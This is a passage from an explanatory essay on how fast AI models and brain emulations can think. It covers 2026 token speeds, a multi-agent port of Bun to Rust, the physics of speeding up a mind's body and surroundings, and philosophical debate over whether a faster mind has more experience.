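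Software and tuning can also raise speeds quickly. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports that a single session reached 848 tokens per second, up from 596 about a month earlier on the same rack of Nvidia chips. The test did not measure the rack's total output when serving many users.

Companies sell some of this speed as a premium service. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announces a mode that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 14 times its standard speed. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that runs about 2.5 times faster than usual, according to *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*. The table compares these with Kimi K2.6, using the median provider's speed as its ordinary speed. Some of the figures are published speeds multiplied or divided by the published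 ratios.

| Model | Ordinary tokens per second | Fast tokens per second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68 | 170 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54 | 750 | 14 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43 | 981 | 23 |

The ordinary speeds are still close to Erdil's 50 tokens per second, although the models are far more capable than those of January 2024. Companies seem to have used most of the improvement in hardware for better models and more users, and relatively little for faster answers, though the fast speeds show that much faster answers were possible.

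Cerebras' *Why the AI Race Shifted to Speed* (2026) reports more than 1,200 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark. Part of that speed comes from the model's smaller size, which reduces the computation needed per token, rather than from better hardware.

### Tokens, words and thoughts

A token of English text averages about three-quarters of a word, so a model generating 50 tokens per second writes about 38 words per second. A person giving a talk at 160 words per minute speaks 2.7 words per second, and a typical silent reader, at 240 words per minute, reads four. The model is about 14 times faster than the speaker and nine times faster than the reader. At 750 tokens per second, it is about 210 times faster than the speaker and 140 times faster than the reader.

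Erdil described 50 tokens per second as close to human reading speed, which understates AI's speed advantage. In the discussion under his post, he converted that rate to about 20 words per second and compared it with a quick typist's one word per second. He was answering a reader who claimed that AI does every task it can do "far far faster" than people, and he pointed out that computers multiply large numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do but were only about 20 times faster at producing text.

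Comparing how fast people and models produce words measures only their output, and tokens are not units of thought. A person may think for a minute before saying a sentence. Many language models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the number of tokens they use varies greatly. A model that generates 750 tokens per second but uses 15,000 to finish takes 20 seconds, twice as long as a model that generates 50 per second and uses 500.

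More tokens don't always mean better thinking. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) compares translation models with and without reasoning. The extra tokens made translation more expensive, and the quality score was slightly more than one percentage point lower, though translation may gain unusually little from reasoning.

An AI that matches human quality may still work more slowly than a human. A comment under Erdil's post gives the example of chess in 1997, when a program running on a home computer needed vastly more time than the best players to match them.

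### Porting Bun in eleven days

Timing a whole task avoids the problem of choosing a unit. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the programmer Jarred Sumner used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner chose Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that were causing crashes.

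Sumner merged the new code 11 days after the translation began, with Bun passing all its tests. He estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. By that estimate, the work went about 33 times faster in elapsed time.

Most of this 33-fold gain seems to have come from running many agents (copies of the model working on their own parts of the job), not from the speed of any one of them. About 64 agents were at work at the peak, and if all of them had worked around the clock for 11 days, they would have put in 16,900 hours. Three engineers working 2,000 hours each would put in 6,000, so each agent would have achieved about a third as much per hour as an engineer. The true figure is probably higher, since the agents were not all busy throughout.

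The agents' output supports the same conclusion. They produced 690 million tokens over the 11 days, an average of 726 per second. That is only 11 per second for each of the 64 agents, well below the ordinary speeds in the table above. Agents also had to read code and wait for other programs to finish, and two agents reviewed what each writer produced.

A single agent writing 50 tokens per second would have needed 160 days to write 690 million tokens. At GPT-5.6 Sol's fast speed of 750 tokens per second, it would have needed 10.6 days, about as long as the whole project took. These figures assume that the agent never has to wait, but this project involved a lot of waiting. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the initial translation at about two days. None of the translated code worked at first. The agents then had to fix about 16,000 compiler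 errors and repeatedly run the program's tests, some of which take more than a minute each. A slow disk also froze the work for minutes at a time.

Sumner has an interest in the result, because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The year of human work is his estimate, and nobody has done the job without AI to check it. The task also suited AI agents unusually well. They had a complete program to copy and tests with more than a million individual checks, so they could find most of their mistakes without asking anyone. Sumner still spent much of the 11 days monitoring their work and correcting the instructions. The new version had 19 known faults that the old one didn't, all since fixed, and he had not yet released it as a finished version when he published his account in July.

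### What METR's time horizons measure

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes models' 50 per cent time horizons. A model's horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a four-hour horizon therefore succeeds at about half of the tasks that take skilled people four hours. Its horizon would be the same whether the model itself needed ten minutes or two days for such a task, although the measure is easy to mistake for speed.

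If the horizon doubles to eight hours, the model can handle longer tasks, but it may be no faster at any of them. Running the same model on hardware that is 14 times faster would leave its horizon unchanged, unless the slower version had been running out of time on the test. To work out a speed-up, METR would also have to time the model. If the model took ten minutes to complete a task that takes a person four hours, it would be 24 times faster than the person at that task.

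## Speeding up a mind together with its surroundings

The agents that translated Bun spent part of their time waiting for compilers, tests and a slow disk. If they had thought ten times faster while everything else stayed the same, each wait would have taken up ten times as much thinking time. The benefit of speeding up a mind therefore depends on how much of its surroundings can speed up with it.

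### When everything speeds up

The simplest case is a simulated world that speeds up as a whole. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) imagines a virtual world like the online game Second Life, populated by emulations. He calls the emulations insiders and the humans who watch from the physical world outsiders. He argues that if the computer speeds up the insiders and their environment by the same factor, the insiders cannot tell that anything has changed.

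As with the simulated neuron, the computer's speed changes how long each step takes to calculate but not the result. Here each state of the program covers a whole world, including its clocks and the insiders' brains and memories. Suppose a simulated kettle boils in three minutes at k = 1. At k = 1,000 it boils in 0.18 seconds of physical time, but the kitchen clock still advances three minutes and the insider still remembers a three-minute wait. The computer could even stop for a year between two states without changing what any insider remembers.

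The argument holds only if nothing enters from outside. Hutter notes that insiders with a window onto the physical world would see that world slow down, and that the people outside would seem slower to them but not stupider. At k = 1,000, a passer-by's half-second step would take about eight subjective minutes.

Outsiders would see the virtual world speed up. They could record it and play it back in slow motion, but they would fall further behind, since at k = 1,000,000 one day of recording contains about 2,700 years of events. Hutter expects that if the speed kept rising, their equipment would eventually be too slow to measure anything but rough statistics. He also suggests that the virtual world would come to look like random noise, because well-compressed information does. That seems doubtful if the outsiders own the computer, since they could use the world's own software to decompress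 its data. The raw signals may therefore still be readable, though the outsiders would not have time to watch everything and might lack the background to understand it.

Both groups would agree about who was faster. Observers of Hutter's virtual world would see its inhabitants speed up. He contrasts this with an astronaut falling into a black hole, who reaches the centre in a finite time by her own watch while distant observers see her slow down more and more.

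A speed-up is therefore a relation between a mind and something else. If a mind runs at k_mind and its surroundings at k_world, then:

apparent pace of the surroundings = k_world / k_mind

A mind running at 1,000 times normal speed in an ordinary world sees exactly what it would see at normal speed in a world slowed to a thousandth of its usual speed, so it cannot tell the two cases apart without an outside clock.

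Hutter uses this equivalence to ask what a mind gains by running faster than its surroundings. It has more time to think about each observation, so it should make better decisions, but it observes less in each subjective hour. Speeding up the environment instead gives the mind more information for each decision but less time to consider it. Hutter points out that someone with slow colleagues would get more done if the colleagues sped up, which for that person is the same as slowing down to match them. He expects both gains to reach a limit, because a mind can draw only so many conclusions from a few observations and process only so many observations in a given amount of thinking.

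### Fast minds and slow computers

In 2011, Jacob Cannell described a mind that sped up a million times while its computers did not. A 1 GHz computer completes a billion clock cycles per physical second, but at k = 1,000,000 that is 1,000 cycles per subjective second, or 1 kHz. Cannell wrote that compiling even a simple program (translating it into instructions the processor can run) would take a subjective year.

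That implies a compilation lasting 32 seconds of physical time, which is long for a simple program. A program that compiled in one second would take 11.6 subjective days, and a large one that needed ten minutes would take 19 subjective years. With any of these delays, a programmer who normally compiles and tests many times a day could not keep working that way.

Cannell placed the mind in a dark room with a text terminal. The room would be dark because smooth video needs about 60 pictures per subjective second, or 60 million per physical second, and no graphics processor can draw them that fast. Text would be much easier to supply. An internet connection that carries a gigabyte per second would seem to the mind to carry a kilobyte per second, roughly the speed of a telephone modem in the early 1990s. A book of 500,000 characters would take about eight subjective minutes to download, far less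 time than it takes to read. He concluded that such a mind would do better at reading and writing than at engineering. If it wrote one book per subjective year, it would finish one every 32 physical seconds.

Several readers objected that anyone able to build such a mind could use the same technology to build massively parallel computers for it. Graphics suit these computers well, because they can compute most of the pixels in a picture separately. Another reader pointed out that the mind could run many workstations at once and work on one part of a program while others compiled. It would then resemble a large team of programmers with almost no need for meetings.

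The reply is right about throughput, but extra processors don't always shorten a wait. Suppose a graphics processor takes 10 milliseconds to draw a detailed scene. If 600,000 of them took turns, they could deliver 60 million pictures per second, but each picture would show the scene as it was 10 milliseconds earlier. At k = 1,000,000, a mind that turned its head would wait 2.8 subjective hours for the view to change. To avoid this delay, the processors would have to divide up each picture and finish it within about 17 nanoseconds, or 33 cycles of a 2 GHz clock. That may be enough time to draw simple scenery with a separate circuit for each pixel, but not elaborate lighting.

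Compiling is harder to divide. If 1 per cent of the work in a 32-second compilation has to happen in order, and 1,000 processors share the rest, the compilation takes 0.35 seconds, or about four subjective days instead of a year. A million processors would save only about nine more subjective hours, because the ordered part alone takes 3.7 days.

Hanson reached a similar conclusion through economics. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994), an early essay on emulations, predicted that fast emulations would find computers less valuable and use them less, though still a great deal. In his later book, Hanson expects limits on device speed to push software towards parallel designs and greatly reduce the use of programs that can only run in sequence. He also expects parallel computing to fall in price faster than serial computing, leading emulations to gradually replace serial programs and non-computer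 tools with parallel programs and more emulations.

### Why computers are the hardest part to speed up

An emulation can run fast because neurons are slow and electronic switches are not. A computer is already made of electronic switches, so it has no such gap to exploit. If f is the fastest clock rate anyone can build, then a mind at speed k has access to:

clock cycles per subjective second = f / k

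A mind at k = 1,000 using a 2 GHz computer gets 2 million clock cycles per subjective second, about as many as a home computer of the early 1980s ran per second, though the mind could have a great many such computers. Switches ten times faster would not remove the problem, because they could either make the computers seem ten times faster at the same k or let the mind run ten times faster with computers that seem no better than before.

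This limit also applies inside Hutter's virtual world. Suppose the world contains an ordinary 1 GHz computer and runs on chips with a 2 GHz clock. Even if the chips needed only one cycle to reproduce each simulated cycle, the whole world could run at no more than k = 2. Above that speed, the simulated computer would lag behind everything else, and its users would notice. A uniform speed-up of a million is therefore plausible for a virtual village with no electronics, but not for a virtual office, unless the office's software can run in parallel.

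Hutter describes a related restriction on the inhabitants of a virtual world with a fixed amount of computing power. They would find it difficult or impossible to build faster virtual computers, because the machine that runs the world does all of a virtual computer's work. They could give one program more power only by taking it from something else, such as the scenery or their own thinking.

Virtual surroundings also become less detailed as speed rises, because a fixed set of graphics processors can do only 1/k as much work per subjective second. Cannell suggested that a mind might move between several virtual worlds. At ordinary speed it could visit a richly detailed one and meet people there. At k = 1,000 it could use one that looked like a simple video game, and at k = 1,000,000 it would have little more than text. At the higher speeds it could keep company only with other fast minds.

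### Bodies a millimetre tall

A mind that handles physical objects needs a body that can keep up with it, and a full-sized body would be a poor choice. A hand that reaches half a metre in half a second moves at an average of one metre per second. At k = 1,000, the same reach would require an average speed of one kilometre per second, about three times the speed of sound in air, and a million times the acceleration.

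A smaller body avoids this, because small things naturally move back and forth more quickly. When something strikes a bar, the bar vibrates, and each vibration lasts about as long as sound takes to travel along the bar and back:

period ≈ 2 × length / speed of sound in the material

A bar a thousandth as long, made of the same material, therefore vibrates a thousand times faster. The same is true of a limb, and a limb that vibrates faster can follow faster commands without bending or wobbling.

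The strength of materials leads to the same result. *Scaling laws*, a set of notes on shrinking machines, describes a machine in which a rope jerks a weight back and forth. If every dimension shrinks to a third, the weight has a 27th of its former mass, and the rope has a ninth of its former cross-section and so a ninth of its strength. The rope can give the weight three times the acceleration before it breaks, and the weight has a third as far to go. The acceleration needed is proportional to the distance times the square of the frequency, so the machine can run three times as fast.

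Hanson applies this rule to emulations. An emulation k times as fast as a person 1.8 metres tall would be 1.8 / k metres tall. In his 1994 example, a body 7 millimetres tall moves 260 times faster than a human one and carries its own brain. The brain uses about 16 watts, so Hanson imagines that these emulations would glow like Tinkerbell, or live underwater to keep cool. Billions could live in one high-rise building, and they might plant tiny trees and set up an artificial sun that rose 260 times a day.

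The glow is a reasonable guess. A human body has about 1.8 square metres of skin, which becomes 27 square millimetres at this scale. To get rid of 16 watts by radiation alone, that surface would have to be at about 1,500 degrees Celsius, roughly the temperature of the glowing soot in a candle flame. Moving air would cool it well below that, and water would cool it further.

Hanson's 2016 book describes emulations at k = 1,000 with bodies about a millimetre tall. Fitting a brain into one would be very difficult. The brain cavity would hold about 1.4 × 10^17 atoms, or 1,400 for each of 10^14 synapses, and those atoms would also have to supply the wiring and cooling. His 1994 essay already relies on molecular-scale mechanical computers, which nobody has made.

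He also suggests keeping the brain elsewhere and controlling the body remotely. At k = 1,000, a signal travelling at the speed of light to a body one kilometre away and back takes about 7 microseconds, or 7 subjective milliseconds, which the emulation probably wouldn't notice.

### How the world would feel at that size

To an emulation in one of these bodies, a real millimetre would look like a metre and a real millisecond would seem to last a second. Both distances and times appear k times larger, so:

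apparent speed = (k × distance) / (k × time) = real speed

apparent acceleration = (k × distance) / (k × time)² = real acceleration / k

Speeds therefore look the same to the mind as they do to a person. Light takes 17 nanoseconds to cross a room five metres wide. It crosses a room five millimetres wide in 17 picoseconds, which at k = 1,000 is again 17 subjective nanoseconds. Sound also seems to travel at its usual speed, but voices have to be a thousand times higher in pitch, so a 440 Hz note becomes 440,000 Hz.

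Gravity is an acceleration, so it seems k times weaker. At k = 1,000 it would feel less than a hundredth as strong as gravity on the Moon. A cup dropped from what looked like a metre up would take 14 subjective seconds to reach the floor, and longer with air resistance. A fall of a real metre would take seven and a half subjective minutes for the same mind.

Hanson notes that winds would seem stronger to an emulation with a small body. A breeze would give the body the same apparent push as it gives a person, but the weight that holds the body to the ground would seem a thousand times less. A breeze that barely ruffles a person's hair could therefore carry the emulation away.

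Hanson also warns that vision would be less sharp and less sensitive in ordinary light, and the loss at k = 1,000 would be severe. A three-millimetre human pupil would shrink to three microns, about six wavelengths of green light, and light spreads out when it passes through so small an opening. The eye could not distinguish two objects less than about 12 degrees apart, slightly more than the width of a fist at arm's length. It would also collect a billionth as much light per subjective second, because its pupil would have a millionth of the area and each second would be a thousandth as long. Full sunlight would seem about as dim as a cloudy, moonless night. The emulation would need disproportionately large eyes, or views from bigger cameras outside its body.

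Other everyday processes change pace by different amounts.

| Process | Physical duration when everything is 1/k as long | How it seems to the mind | Example at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limb vibrating, or light crossing a room | 1/k of the original | Unchanged | 17 nanoseconds to cross the room |
| A cup falling | 1/√k | √k times slower | 14 seconds instead of 0.45 |
| A chemical reaction | Unchanged | k times slower | 17 minutes instead of one second |
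| Heat spreading out of a cup of tea | 1/k² | k times faster | About 2 seconds instead of half an hour |

No body size corrects all of these at once. A larger body would bring the tea closer to normal but make the limbs too slow for the mind.

Living animals show how chemistry limits the speed gained by being small. An elephant is around a hundred times as long as a shrew, yet its reflexes take only about 17 times as long. Across species from bacteria to large vertebrates, top running or swimming speed is roughly proportional to body length, so small and large animals take about the same time to cover their own length. One of Hanson's bodies, 1.8 millimetres tall, would have to move far faster for its size, covering more than 5,000 times its own height every second to match a sprinter at 10 metres per second. Elasticity doesn't prevent this, but muscles run on chemical reactions and nerves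 carry signals at a fixed speed, so the body would need artificial motors and wiring.

### Bodies a thousandth of a millimetre tall

At k = 1,000,000, the same rule gives a body 1.8 microns tall, about as long as a common gut bacterium. At this size the difficulty goes beyond engineering, because atoms don't shrink with the body.

An atom in a solid is roughly a quarter of a nanometre wide, so the body would be about 7,000 atoms tall, with fingers some 60 atoms across. A human hair at this scale would be thinner than a single atom. The brain would have to be outside the body, because the brain cavity would contain only about 140 million atoms, or one for every 700,000 or so synapses in a human brain.

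Heat would make the body hard to control, because the atoms around it would constantly jostle it. The average speed this gives to an object depends on its mass:

typical thermal speed = √(3 × k_B × T / mass)

A 10-gram pen shrunk to suit a body at k = 1,000 has a thermal speed of about 0.035 millimetres per second, which is too slow to notice. Shrunk to suit a body at k = 1,000,000, it has a thermal speed of about 1.1 metres per second. Speeds look the same at every scale, so the pen would tremble violently in the emulation's hand. The emulation couldn't stand still, because thermal jostling at room temperature has enough energy to lift its body about 6 microns, more than three times its height.

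To a sped-up mind, chemical reactions would seem almost frozen. Their rate depends on temperature and concentration, not on the size of the container. Many reactions roughly double in speed for every 10°C of warming, so an extra 100°C might make one run a thousand times faster. But heat speeds up some reactions more than others, which can change what they produce, and living tissue wouldn't survive that much warming.

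A mind at a million times human speed could still control a larger body. If the body were 1.8 millimetres tall, a reach would take half a millisecond, which would feel like about eight minutes to the mind. The mind would be like an engineer who sends instructions to a robot and checks the result later.

### Isolation and changing speed

Critics of Cannell's scenario argued that a human-like mind at k = 1,000,000 would go mad, and one compared its life to years of solitary confinement. It would wait more than a month for a person to finish a sentence. Very few hermits have gone a decade without human contact, and the mind would experience a decade in just over five minutes of physical time.

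The worry has some basis, because an emulation would copy human needs. Hanson also thinks an emulation with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide. But he adds that even crude eyes, ears and fingers might be enough to make its life worth living and its work productive.

Cannell replied that some writers and monks willingly spend long periods alone, and that anyone who could build one fast mind could build two or three to keep each other company. The critic answered that even monks seldom go for months without hearing another person speak, and that minds with fast companions might stop caring about people who took weeks to say anything. Companions do seem to meet the objection about loneliness, but no human example comes close to showing whether a small group would stay sane through centuries together.

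A simpler answer is not to run the mind fast all the time. One reader suggested adding pauses to its program, so that it would speak at full speed, slow down until the person replied, and speed up again. Hanson likewise expects emulations to change speed, either temporarily or by moving to different hardware. If the program stops completely after asking a question, the emulation experiences no wait before the answer, for the same reason that Hutter's insiders could not detect a year-long gap between two states of their world.

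Waiting this way also takes few resources, since a stopped emulation needs only storage and its processors can run another emulation. Running very slowly has a similar effect. AI Impacts observes that an emulation at the slowest speed Hanson thinks worthwhile would reach whatever followed the age of emulations almost at once, even if that age lasted a thousand years. By the figures already given, those thousand years would seem to last about three seconds.

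Pausing removes the boredom of waiting but not the delay. Suppose a mind running at k = 1,000,000 does eight subjective hours of work, which takes 29 milliseconds, and then pauses for an hour until a person answers its question. It completes eight hours of thinking per physical hour, so its average speed is only k = 8. Running at ten million times human speed would leave that average practically unchanged. The mind can avoid this slowdown if it has other work to do while it waits, but at full speed it would then experience the hour as 114 subjective years.

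### What can keep up

As a mind speeds up, some parts of its surroundings seem to change pace more than others. The table shows how some of these parts would seem to the mind at two speeds, assuming that the computers run at 2 GHz and signals travel at the speed of light.

| Part of the surroundings | Can it speed up with the mind? | At k = 1,000 | At k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenery | Yes, with enough parallel hardware | 33,000 clock cycles to draw each picture | 33 cycles to draw each picture |
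| Small machines and bodies | Yes, until atoms and heat interfere | 1.8 millimetres tall | 1.8 microns tall, which fails |
| A signal crossing 10 metres | The distance can shrink | 33 microseconds | 33 milliseconds |
| A program that must run in sequence | No | Runs as if at 2 MHz | Runs as if at 2 kHz |
| A one-second chemical reaction | Only with heat or a catalyst | 17 minutes | 11.6 days |
| A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes | No | Two weeks | 38 years |
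| A person speaking for three seconds | No | 50 minutes | Five weeks |
| A signal to the far side of the Earth and back | No | 2.2 minutes | A day and a half |

Some of these limits depend on how fast everyone else is. Hanson points out that the first emulations would work mostly with ordinary people and with equipment designed for human speeds, so running much faster might not be worth the cost of the hardware. As emulations became more common, whole communities of them could settle on a higher speed and build their offices and machines to match, though colleagues with biological brains could not speed up with them.

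Simulating the slow processes can help only when someone already knows the rules they follow. A virtual laboratory could show a familiar reaction finishing in a microsecond if the computer could calculate it that quickly. But Hutter notes that some things, such as discovering new physics, would be harder or impossible inside a virtual world, since its physics is whatever the programmers put there. To learn anything the programmers did not know, the fast mind would have to run experiments in the physical world and wait for the results.

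## Whether a faster mind has more experience

An emulation that runs for one hour at k = 1,000 does 1,000 hours of thinking. Whether it also has 1,000 hours of experience is a separate question, and it matters a great deal if the emulation is in pain.

The emulation has experience only if it is conscious. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. Their median estimates were a 90 per cent chance that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience and a 65 per cent chance that such a system will exist by 2100. People who study digital minds may be more likely than others to believe such minds are possible, which could have raised these estimates.

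A program passes through the same states at any speed. For the emulation to have the same experience at any speed, its experience must also depend on the computation and not on physical timing.

### Theories that tie experience to physical timing

In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen mentions Ian Phillips's "mirroring principle", which holds that an experience must have any temporal property it represents, so an experience of a minute of music must last a minute. An emulation running at k = 1,000 would get through a simulated minute of music in 60 milliseconds. If Phillips is right, it couldn't have experienced a minute of music in that time, although its program would make it say that it had.

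The cognitive scientists Tim van Gelder and Robert Port object more generally to describing the mind as a sequence of computational steps. They argue that mental processes unfold in real time, so a description that gives only the order of the steps is incomplete. If so, the computation alone doesn't determine what an emulation experiences. But their view doesn't imply that a fast emulation has less experience, since a system in which every process runs 1,000 times faster still goes through the same states with the same relative timing. Defenders of the computational view reply that their models can simply include how long each step takes.

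Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, holds that consciousness depends on the physical pattern of cause and effect inside a system, not on the program it runs. Its supporters conclude that an emulation on a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness at any speed. Hardware wired like a brain might be conscious, and the theory does not obviously rule out its experience speeding up with its circuits.

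It is also possible that experience depends on some brain process that nobody can speed up. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this would have absurd results. Suppose two emulations at k = 1,000 have an hour's conversation in 3.6 seconds. If their experience kept its original pace, then by the time they said goodbye, they would have experienced only its first 3.6 seconds. The argument assumes that a person's experience of a conversation keeps up with the brain activity that produces it. Most people would accept this assumption, but it is close to what Phillips's principle rules out.

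### The case for counting subjective time

Bostrom and Yudkowsky use their example of the falling coffee mug to ask whether, if a fast emulation and a person are both in pain, the emulation's pain is more urgent to relieve. They also ask how long a four-year prison sentence should last for an emulation. At a thousandfold speedup, four calendar years would be 4,000 subjective years, while four subjective years would pass in 35 hours.

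They propose, without argument, a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, under which the subjective length of an experience is what counts when its length matters morally in itself. Bostrom (2006), in *Desire, time and ethical weight*, had already taken the similar position that the duration of desires should be measured in subjective time.

The main argument for the principle is that, given the same inputs, a one-hour run at k = 1,000 contains every thought, memory and twinge of pain in a 1,000-hour run at k = 1. In *Sentience and clock speed*, a forum thread that Brian Tomasik began in 2011, Pablo Stafforini concluded that both runs contain the same quantity of pain, and that the fast run only fits it into less time. Tomasik agreed that if an algorithm for happiness takes 20 steps, those steps matter equally however quickly a computer runs them.

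In *Subjective Duration*, the philosopher Geoffrey Lee (2013) makes the same point with a choice between two hours of equally intense pain. During one of them, all the processing in your brain runs twice as fast, so that hour is just like two ordinary hours of pain. He writes that it is common sense to choose the hour at normal speed.

Counting physical time instead has strange results. A company could make an emulation's headache a thousand times less bad by running the emulation on a computer a thousand times faster, even though the emulation would have the same thoughts about the headache and make the same complaints.

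### What felt duration might be

Mogensen's challenge is to explain what makes an experience longer for the person who has it. The difference must lie in the experience itself, in what he calls its felt duration, and not just in a belief about how much time has passed. Someone who has been in pain for six minutes but believes it was five is no better off for the mistake. Mogensen examines two accounts of felt duration that he finds plausible and argues that neither gives a reason to care about it for its own sake.

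On the cognitivist account, which Phillips and Valtteri Arstila defend, people sense how fast outside events unfold compared with their own thoughts, so the world seems to slow down when their thoughts speed up. This would explain why people in accidents often describe time stretching out. Likewise, a cup falling in the physical world would seem to fall slowly to an emulation running at k = 1,000.

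Mogensen replies that a pain is no worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts and memories move faster relative to outside events. Faster thinking might leave more room for dread, which could make the pain more intense, but then the intensity would make it worse, not the speed. He adds that amounts of thought have no natural unit, so comparisons between very different minds may be meaningless. That problem doesn't arise when comparing two runs of one emulation, because they go through the same thoughts.

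The other account treats experience as a series of separate frames, like a film. Some experiments support this. A spinning disc can appear to turn backwards in steady light, an illusion that also occurs in films because a camera takes separate pictures. Michael Herzog and colleagues found evidence that the brain updates what a person consciously sees in windows of around 450 milliseconds. The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme proposes that each frame feels like one unit of time, so an event with more frames feels longer.

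Mogensen doubts that the number of frames matters in itself, because a mind without frames seems possible. If such a mind had one continuous experience whenever it was awake, judging pain by the number of experiences would imply that eight hours of unbroken pain is no worse than one second of it. He therefore considers two other reasons why more frames might be worse.

More frames might capture peaks of pain that fewer frames would average out. Suppose the badness of a pain at each moment is the square of its intensity, and its intensity is 8 in one moment and 2 in the next. With one frame for each moment, the total badness is 64 + 4 = 68. If one long frame averaged the intensity to 5 across both moments, the total would be 25 + 25 = 50. This gives no reason to think that more frames make a steady pain worse, since averaging leaves a steady intensity unchanged.

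Alternatively, there might be unnoticed gaps between frames in which a person feels nothing, and extra frames might fill them with pain. If each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap y milliseconds, filling every gap makes the pain worse by at most:

maximum increase = 1 + y / x

If frames of experience last 10 milliseconds and the gaps between them last 40, closing the gaps could increase the time spent in pain by at most a factor of five. A factor of 1,000 would require a person to be unconscious for 99.9 per cent of ordinary waking life. Even then, the pain would be worse only because it filled more physical time. The explanation fails completely for an emulation, because a faster computer shortens the frames as much as the gaps and leaves the proportion of time in pain unchanged.

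### Simone and her copies

Many people find the argument from identical runs more convincing than any theory of felt duration, so Mogensen answers it separately. He imagines that tiny probes record all the activity in a woman's nervous system throughout her life. After the woman, Simone, dies, computers replay the recording as a simulation, sometimes in less than an hour and sometimes over decades. If the copies are conscious, it is natural to think that each life feels equally good or bad to its subject.

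One argument for this is that the copies cannot tell their lives apart. Mogensen objects that whether they can depends on which moments of the two lives are compared. Ten minutes of clock time after each run begins, one copy may be a baby and the other an adult. Their experiences match only if the comparison uses subjective time, which assumes the point in dispute.

He also considers allowing any one-to-one matching of moments. A mind with almost no memory might feel a constant pain for one second, and another might feel the same pain for two. Each moment t of the shorter pain can be paired with the moment 2t of the longer one, and neither mind could tell the paired moments apart. Yet the two-second pain seems worse. If it is, experiences can be indistinguishable in this sense without being equally bad.

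His example is less damaging to the view that the amount of experience depends on the amount of computation. If a computer ran at the same speed for both pains, the two-second pain would take twice as many steps, and a supporter of subjective time would agree that it was worse. If the computer instead produced the longer pain by running the same steps at half speed, that pain would not obviously be worse, and to say that it was would assume the point in dispute.

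Another argument for treating Simone's copies equally is that they all run the same computation, and the standard mathematical description of a computation doesn't specify how long each step takes. Mogensen replies that this is a known limitation of the description. He seems right, since time may matter to a process even if a model of that process leaves it out.

### Replies to Mogensen

A reader of Mogensen's summary of the paper raised an objection about processors. Lowering a chip's clock rate lengthens the wait before the next pulse without slowing the signals. The reader thought that this wait should matter no more than a period of unconsciousness. On a chip whose signals settle in half a nanosecond, slowing the clock from 2 GHz to 2 MHz would add almost 500 nanoseconds of waiting to each cycle. Anyone who thinks the slower run contains 1,000 times as much pain must say that the emulation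 suffers while the chip is idle. The objection is a good one, but it applies only to changes in the waiting time, not to comparisons between chips whose signals move at different speeds.

*The Subject in Subjective Time* rejects the frame account because extra frames without faster thinking would give a person a sharper picture of events but not more time. It accepts that felt duration depends on the speed of thought, but distinguishes a person's thoughts from their perceptual processes. If only the thoughts speed up, the person's mind races, but if the perceptual processes speed up too, the world appears in slow motion.

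On this view, a faster mind means that there is more of the subject for the pain to happen to. The thesis expresses the difference with two integrals:

counting physical time: total = ∫ E(t) dt

counting the subject's time: total = ∫ E(t) × T′(t) dt

Here E(t) is how good or bad the experience is at physical time t, and T′(t) is how fast the subject's mind is running, which is k for an emulation at a steady speed. At k = 1,000, a constant pain of one unit lasting one physical minute therefore adds up to one unit-minute by physical time and 1,000 unit-minutes by the subject's time.

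According to *The Subject in Subjective Time*, Mogensen responded that a person may be better identified with her feelings than with her thoughts, in which case the speed of thought need not change how much of the person there is. The thesis replies that physical time would be an odd measure of other things that happen in a mind. A brain running twice as fast fires twice as many spikes per minute, and nobody would insist that the number of spikes had stayed the same. This weakens the assumption that physical time is the default measure of experience, but it doesn't show that experience comes in amounts as spikes do. The thesis presents its conclusion as tentative.

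Lee rejects the principle for a different reason. Although his own example seems to suggest otherwise, he holds that a stretch of experience has only the length it seems to have had when the person looks back, and no built-in felt length. On his view, the emulation may not have had an exact number of hours of experience.

In an earlier version of *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen (2023) suggested that neither kind of duration may matter in itself. Longer pains might be worse because of some deeper property that usually comes with length, and all of Simone's copies might share it. This seems to fit the examples better than physical duration does, but nobody has identified the property.

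### Time that drags and lights that flicker

People's reports that a minute felt like an hour are weak evidence about an emulation with a faster clock. One student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes, but his brain had not run through five minutes of its normal activity. When researchers tested people during a frightening free fall, they found no improvement in people's ability to distinguish events close together in time.

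A distortion of perceived time can also affect one sense and not another. In the "oddball" effect, an unusual item in a series seems to last longer than the others. Lee cites experiments in which a sound seemed to last longer but a light flickering at the same moment did not seem to slow down. Speeding up an emulation, by contrast, would affect hearing, sight and thought equally.

Asking the emulation wouldn't help either. If its surroundings sped up with it, it would report that time was passing normally, like the insiders in Hutter's virtual world. Reports that time is dragging depend on a change within one mind, and the emulation would have no change to notice.

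Biologists measure how fast a light must flicker before an animal sees it as steady. This rate is about 60 Hz in humans, 146 Hz in the pied flycatcher, a small bird, and between 200 and 350 Hz in honeybees, dragonflies and flies. Rethink Priorities' *The subjective experience of time* draws partly on this kind of evidence to estimate a roughly 70 per cent chance that species differ in subjective time in ways that matter morally.

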